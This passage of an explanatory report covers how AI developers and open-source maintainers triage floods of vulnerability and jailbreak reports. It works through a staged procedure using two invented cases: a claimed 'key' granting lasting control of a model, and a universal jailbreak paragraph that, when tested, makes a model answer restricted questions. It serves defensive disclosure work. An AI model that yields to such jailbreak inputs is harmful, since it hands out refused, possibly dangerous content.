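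HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it introduced such measures and around 25% afterwards. These percentages don't show how many valid reports the platform lost. If submissions fell from 100, with 46 valid, to 40, with 30 valid, the invalid share would drop from 54% to 25%, but about a third of the valid reports would be lost.

Oyama and colleagues built a model that includes this loss. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and participation rules make reporting harder for researchers but don't affect attackers, who never file reports. As the rules get stricter, researchers leave, attackers find more flaws first, and the company spends less on triage. The company gains overall only if its triage burden was heavy enough. In the main example, where a stricter rule cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, that burden must exceed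 0.21 in the model's units. Strict rules are riskier for companies that would lose more in a breach, because the threshold rises to 0.85 if a breach would cost about three times as much.

The 0.21 is illustrative. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' success rate, the break-even point fell, and the same rule could change from harmful to helpful. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting its bounties has no reason to want stricter rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less. The model also leaves out spam, and reducing spam is the main benefit of the rules.

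Its warning about statistics is more convincing. The researchers who remain face fewer rivals, so each one's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises by about a third in the main example. A platform that tracks success per researcher would see an improvement even as the total number of flaws found fell.

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test companies can apply to their own records. A rule has certainly helped if the money saved on triage and bounties exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $600,000 a year and a breach costs $500,000. The rule has paid for itself if the company receives one fewer severe report, but if it receives two fewer, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find the unreported flaws. Severe reports are so rare that a company may need years of records to distinguish a real drop from chance.

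### Locked doors and tired maintainers

Ellis calls limits on reporters a "Band-Aid". He accepts them as a way to gain time but thinks they fix the wrong part of the process, because a flaw puts people at risk whoever finds it and the bottleneck is that companies can't process the reports they receive. He would improve the quality of reports by educating researchers and giving them better tools.

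A requirement for proof can also exclude honest reporters. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers closed the reports because they wanted evidence of exploitation. To get that evidence, GitGuardian would have had to use the keys to attack someone's system.

Doing nothing also drives researchers away. Shubham Shah, a well-known researcher, says companies now take far longer to act on real flaws. He can't see himself continuing to send original work to programmes that treat him like someone with no credibility, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. His complaint is an argument for using reputation, but only to decide whose reports to read first, which a team can do without refusing anyone else's.

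Maintainers reply that they have nobody left to process the reports. Stenberg says the median number of maintainers for most open-source projects is one. In May 2026 he wrote that security reports were taking up almost all his days, that he was working more than before, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. By October all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded. He told an audience member whose project's reports had risen by 600% that every way of limiting reports makes reporting harder for everyone.

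Ellis's criticism is therefore much stronger against a large company than against curl. A volunteer who closes the inbox for July may be preventing a collapse that would leave nobody to read reports in August. A company that sells access to an AI model can hire more triagers, and if it caps reports instead, it should count the true reports it loses among the cap's drawbacks.

### Easing the load without turning people away

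Curl now handles most claimed vulnerabilities in public. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to post low- or medium-severity flaws on its open issue tracker and to report only the more serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer labels each claim for assessment and anyone can argue about whether it is a vulnerability. He doesn't expect each report to take less effort, but he hopes more people will share the work. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to adopt similar policies.

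Attackers can read the tracker too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. That extra time would be unacceptable for a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon. An AI developer could still publicly discuss jailbreaks that produce only rude language, which would leave its specialists more time for the dangerous ones.

A shared reporting hub could help with claims about every model. Report A's writer sent it to six companies. If each spends an hour on it, they use six hours in total to learn the same thing. A hub could run one test and send everyone the result. The single form that Longpre and colleagues propose would be a start, but companies would also have to agree to share results and trust one another's tests.

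Better templates are easier to introduce. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, and a working group at the Open Source Security Foundation is developing guidance and model policies for maintainers. Forms once deterred careless people because they took time to fill in, but a language model can now complete one in seconds. By Spence's logic, the useful fields are those that are still hard to complete without a real flaw, such as the result of a test the team can repeat.

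AI can also screen reports. HackerOne recommends AI triage tools with human oversight, and Anthropic has suggested using models for a first check of whether a report is correct and how severe it is. Walton (2026) replies in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that a project would first need a thorough set of positive and negative test cases. Published error rates for this kind of screening are hard to find. Stenberg says AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, so letting a model close reports on that basis would be risky.

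Finding duplicates is safer to start with, because a person can check a suggested match by reading the two reports. Linus Torvalds complains of "enormous duplication" on the Linux security list, where different people find the same flaws with the same tools. At Directus, about 40% of recent reports were duplicates. A team in that position could shorten its queue by that much without excluding anyone, provided somebody confirms each match before closing the second report.

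## A staged procedure, worked through

The five stages below are a proposal based on the evidence on base rates, wording and reproduction. Quick checks should come first because most reports will fail one of them. Some of the stages match what existing programmes do, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | Time limit | Person responsible | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm scope, look for duplicates | 5 minutes | Triager on duty | Forward to the right team, or merge with an earlier report |
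| 2. Verify checkable facts | 10 minutes | Same triager | Close if *pV* is now below the cost of going on |
| 3. Ask for a testable claim | 10 minutes, plus up to two weeks' wait | Same triager | Close and say what is missing |
| 4. Run a small reproduction | 1 hour | An engineer | Close and give the result |
| 5. Hand over to a specialist | 3 days | A named specialist | Confirm, downgrade or close |

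When the time for a check runs out, the person responsible either decides how to end the check or gets a colleague's agreement to continue. Suppose 100 reports arrive, and 60 pass the first stage, 40 the second, 15 the third and 3 the fourth. If every check uses its full time, the first three stages take 25 hours in total, the reproductions take 15 hours and the specialist's work takes 72 hours. Giving all 100 reports to the specialist would take 2,400 hours.

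### Where existing programmes agree and differ

Chromium's triagers work in a similar order. They skim a report for plausibility, check that the evidence is attached, look for duplicates and judge the severity. They try to reproduce the flaw only after these checks, and Chromium tells them not to try if the severity is low. Flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine go straight to that engine's own triager. An AI developer could likewise send biology claims straight to a biology specialist. The short time limits also look realistic. Chromium has two triagers on shift. If 300 reports came in over a week, two people working 40 hours each would have 16 minutes per report.

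The US coordination centre CERT/CC checks scope first. According to its *Report Credibility*, a report that would be out of scope even if true does not need a credibility assessment. An AI developer, though, should usually forward out-of-scope reports.

Chromium tends to close doubtful reports, while CERT/CC starts by presuming a report is credible, because it would rather do some extra work on a bad report than reject a good one. The procedure proposed here asks for the evidence Chromium asks for, but gives the reporter time to send it. The two-week wait, the time limits and the question about what would refute the claim are all untested.

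### Scoring the two invented reports

CERT/CC also objects to scoring because it considers the signs for and against a report too different in kind to add up on one scale. The probabilities below are guesses, and replacing them with real ones would require the measurements described earlier. But writing them down lets a team see which guesses would change a decision.

Staff time costs $150 an hour. The team classes Report A as "lasting control of a model by an outsider", with a *V* of $10 million and a starting probability of 1 in 20,000. It classes Report B as a universal jailbreak, with a *V* of $500,000 and a starting probability of 1 in 60, estimated from the invented developer's 40 failed claims.

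**Scope and duplicates.** The triager finds no old ticket resembling Report A. Report B arrived through the security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, so she forwards it to the safety team. She leaves the probability for each report unchanged.

**Checkable facts.** Report A names no model version, date or account, so there is nothing to look up. It also uses about thirty undefined terms, and the invented likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers its probability to 1 in 100,000. CERT/CC would also count against it that it is vague about which products are affected, but would not count bad grammar, since many reporters write in a second language. Report B's model version existed on 3 March, and the account opened 20 conversations that day. If true reports pass this check twice as often as false ones, the odds rise from 1:59 to 2:59, a probability of about 1 in 31.

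**A testable claim.** Report A's *pV* is now $100. That justifies a four-minute letter, which costs $10, but not an hour of testing. The triager asks for the phrase. The writer sends four more pages of chatbot replies and says he will reveal the key only to the chief executive. If people with a working key refuse such a request a tenth as often as people without one, the probability drops to 1 in a million and *pV* to $10, about the cost of another letter. She closes the report and tells the writer what would reopen it.

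The team asks Report B's writer one question, which is what result would make her withdraw the claim. She answers that 20 refusals would. If reporters with true claims are 1.5 times as likely to give a clear answer as those with false ones, the odds that her claim is true become 3 to 59, a probability of about 1 in 21.

Report B's *pV* is about $24,000, which easily justifies spending an hour on a **small reproduction**. Using a fresh account, an engineer asks 20 harmless questions that the model has been told to refuse, each with and without the paragraph. The model answers 13 with it and 1 without. The paragraph clearly has an effect, but the test doesn't cover the biology filters, because harmless questions don't set them off. If a true universal jailbreak is 30 times as likely as a false claim to produce this result, the probability that the claim is true rises to 60%.

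A specialist runs the paragraph on the company's restricted questions and finds most of the answers accurate and detailed. The team confirms the report and starts work on a fix.

| After stage | Report A: minutes | Report A: *p* | Report B: minutes | Report B: *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 1 in 60 |
| 1. Scope and duplicates | 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 | 1 in 60 |
| 2. Facts | 6 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 31 |
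| 3. Testable claim | 9 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 21 |
| 4. Reproduction | Not run | Closed | 60 | 60% |
| 5. Specialist | Not run | Closed | Up to 3 days | Confirmed |

Report A took 19 minutes, and Report B took 79 before the specialist saw it. The decisions don't depend on precise estimates. A team that started Report B at 1 in 1,000 would estimate about 1 in 330 by the time it reached the reproduction, with a *pV* of $1,500, still ten times the cost of the hour. A team that thought Report A was ten times as likely would write more letters, but it would still have nothing to test without the phrase.

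### When new evidence arrives

Three weeks later, Report A's writer sends the phrase and a recording of it working. This removes the penalty for withholding the phrase, so the probability returns to 1 in 100,000 and *pV* to $100. The test the triager drafted for him takes half an hour of staff time, spread over two days, and costs $75, so it is now worth running. Chromium tells triagers to assume that a test case may be malicious and to use a disposable virtual machine unless they fully understand it. Testing a strange phrase calls for similar care, with an isolated account and no real data.

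In the first conversation, the model answers 19 of the 20 harmless questions that it refuses without the phrase. The next day, in a new conversation, it refuses all 20. The claim of lasting control has failed, but the writer has found a jailbreak. The triager logs it as a new claim in Report B's group and passes it to the specialist.

If the effect had survived overnight, the team should have suspected its own set-up first, since somebody might have left the model's memory switched on. Suppose the result were 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds that the claim was true would then be about 1 to 10, so it would still probably be false, but its *pV* would exceed $900,000. A second engineer should then drop other work and repeat the test with a different account and model. Another equally strong result, with no shared source of error, would raise the odds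 to 1,000 to 1, and that would be a good time to warn other companies.

Now suppose Report B's log is fabricated. The company's records show no conversations from that account on 3 March. The triager asks whether the writer used another account, another company's product or a different time zone, and the records rule out each explanation the writer gives. Applying the invented ratio of 0.04 for a false central fact lowers the probability from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 1,500.

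*pV* is still about $340, more than the cost of an hour, because the paragraph is attached and anyone can try it. In a busy week, the team would run better tests first. When the engineer gets to this one, the model refuses all 20 questions, and the team closes the report. The team should reply that the log doesn't match the company's records and that the paragraph had no effect, without speculating about motive. It can also assign a lower starting probability to the writer's next report.

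### What may skip the queue

Some reports can't wait their turn, but anyone can call a report urgent. Each exception therefore needs evidence beyond the reporter's own description.

| Exception | What it skips | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that attackers are already using the flaw | The queue and the two-week wait | An affected account, time or file that the team can find in its own records |
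| A credible threat of publication | The queue, but none of the stages | A date, with the method or a draft |
| Harm that could not be undone | Everything before the specialist | The exact input, and a type of harm assigned by the team |

Chromium's triagers start a discussion in the team's chat as soon as someone reports that attackers are using a flaw. They also read reports from corporate security teams first, because these are very likely to be valid and usually concern attacks already under way. An unknown reporter has no track record, so a triager should spend ten minutes searching the company's logs for the reported activity before waking anyone up.

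A threat to publish doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, but it leaves less time to check. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, warns that when researchers can't get a company's attention, important flaws end up published without a fix or sold to people who supply criminals. The team gives Report A no special treatment for its Friday deadline, because the writer has shown no method that he could publish, and rewarding bare threats would soon bring more of them.

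Publication may also matter less than it once did. In the mailing-list discussion that Walton joined, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume any flaw found with a language model is trivial for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. If he is right, a real flaw of this kind is urgent even before anyone threatens to publish it.

Irreversible harm is different because a company can reset a leaked password but can't recall instructions for a weapon. CERT/CC's published rules are inconsistent here. The text of *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* has analysts decline any report that isn't credible, but its decision table has them act on such a report if the reported vulnerability affects several suppliers, would be highly useful to attackers and could seriously harm public safety. The table is easier to read in CERT/CC's *Coordination Triage Decisions*.

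The table is the better rule, provided the analyst fills it in from the evidence. Report A would qualify for this exception if judged only by its own claims, so the exception requires the exact input. A second person should approve every exception, and the team should count how many of the excepted reports turn out to be true.

### What to write back

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests contacting a reporter within a set time, such as two to three business days. Seth Larson, who works on security for the programming language Python, advises maintainers to put "near zero" effort into answering sloppy reports, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*. A prepared letter costs little more than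 that, and it gives a reporter with a real flaw a way to prove it. This one asks for evidence:

> Thank you for your report. To test it, we need the exact text you entered, with any attachments; the model version, where you used it and the date; and how many times you tried it, including failures. Please also tell us what result would convince you that the claim is wrong. Short notes are fine. If the model's answers could help someone cause harm, please send only the method, through the private form. If we haven't heard from you by [date], we will close the report, but you can reopen it by replying.

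The line about short notes is there because many reports have become as long as blog posts, as *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes. A refusal can be shorter still:

> We have closed your report because we could not test it without the phrase you describe. We have not concluded that you are wrong. If you send the phrase, we will try it on 20 questions and tell you the result. Replying to this message reopens the report.

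If the team did run a test, the second sentence should give the version, the date and the result instead. A team should promise a test only if it will run one. Both letters are drafts, and a team can judge them by counting how many reporters reply with something usable.

### Reporters who seem distressed

Some reporters write at four in the morning, say they haven't slept, or believe that a chatbot has given them a mission to warn the world. Guidance on this situation is thin. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, from March 2026, says there is no handbook even for friends and family. The closest substitute is Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019), a set of guidelines for people without clinical training. It advises them to:

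- acknowledge how the person feels, using the person's own terms
- avoid speculating about a diagnosis
- neither agree with a delusion nor argue, reason or joke about it
- make clear what help they are willing and able to give

These guidelines rest on expert agreement, not on trials of what works. *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (Cottrill, Bond and colleagues, 2021) explains that two panels rated 515 statements. One panel was made up of professionals, and the other of people who had experienced psychosis or cared for someone with it. The guidelines include the 325 statements that at least 80% of each panel endorsed. They mostly concern in-person conversations and predate today's chatbots.

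The advice not to reason about a delusion seems to conflict with triage, which consists of reasoning about claims. But a triager can't tell from an email whether a belief is a delusion, and any reporter is owed the result of a test. Allan Brooks, after all, changed his mind because of an outside answer. A reasonable compromise is to state the result once, plainly, and not to debate it. For example:

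> Thank you for telling us about the Sovereign Key. You wrote that you have hardly slept and feel responsible for what happens next. That sounds exhausting. We tried the key on [date], and it had no effect the next day. Now that you have reported it, we don't need you to do any more work on it. We have no record of a chatbot contacting us about this. If things feel too much, we hope you will talk to someone you trust or to your doctor.

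The triager should mention only feelings that the researcher has described, and include the sentence about the chatbot only if the researcher believes a chatbot has alerted the company. A person should write the letter, since reassurance from another chatbot could make the problem worse.

The Human Line, a peer support group that Brooks helped found, has about 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2026). In Futurism's *Reality Check*, moderators and members say it has helped several people who were close to a breakdown avoid one, though that is the group's own account. Recommending the group to someone who hasn't asked would amount to a diagnosis, so it is best to suggest it only to reporters who say they are worried about their own chatbot use. If a message mentions suicide or hurting someone, the triager should immediately bring in a colleague, chosen in advance, who has emergency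 contacts for the places where users live.

### A large company and a three-person nonprofit

A large company can staff every stage, so its main risk is that a serious report never reaches the right person. Munro finds that junior analysts at outside bounty platforms don't always recognise how severe a flaw is, and he recommends a direct route to the company for researchers who don't want a reward. CISA advises keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.

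At a nonprofit with three staff that offers an advice chatbot built on a large developer's model, one person can handle the first three stages. CERT/CC accepts that one person may fill every role when few reports come in, but it warns about burnout, so a colleague should take over regularly. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes a runbook and letter templates that a small team could adapt.

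The nonprofit can't run the reproduction, and it may not be able to check the facts either. If it received Report B, only the developer could look up the 20 conversations. Without that check, the probability would be about 1 in 40 after the writer's reply. Suppose a consultant would charge $2,000 for a test and the flaw would cost the nonprofit $50,000. *pV* is about $1,250, less than the fee, so hiring the consultant isn't worthwhile. Forwarding the report to the developer takes ten minutes, and only the developer can fix the model.

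If the developer doesn't answer, the nonprofit can turn to an outside coordinator, which CISA suggests can stand in for an organisation's own programme. But CERT/CC, one such coordinator, often declines reports about software with few users and gives low priority to those without a proof of concept or a proposed patch. It also normally expects someone to have contacted the supplier first. The nonprofit should therefore describe the flaw as one in the developer's model, which many people use, and attach the paragraph and the dates of its unanswered emails.

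The nonprofit does have one advantage over a large company, because it can switch its chatbot off with little disruption. A shutdown could cost a large company millions, whereas the nonprofit's staff might spend a day answering questions by email. If a report suggests that the chatbot is leaking what users tell it, switching it off while the developer investigates may take less work than any test. With only three staff, the nonprofit should decide in advance who may switch it off and make sure at least two of them know how.
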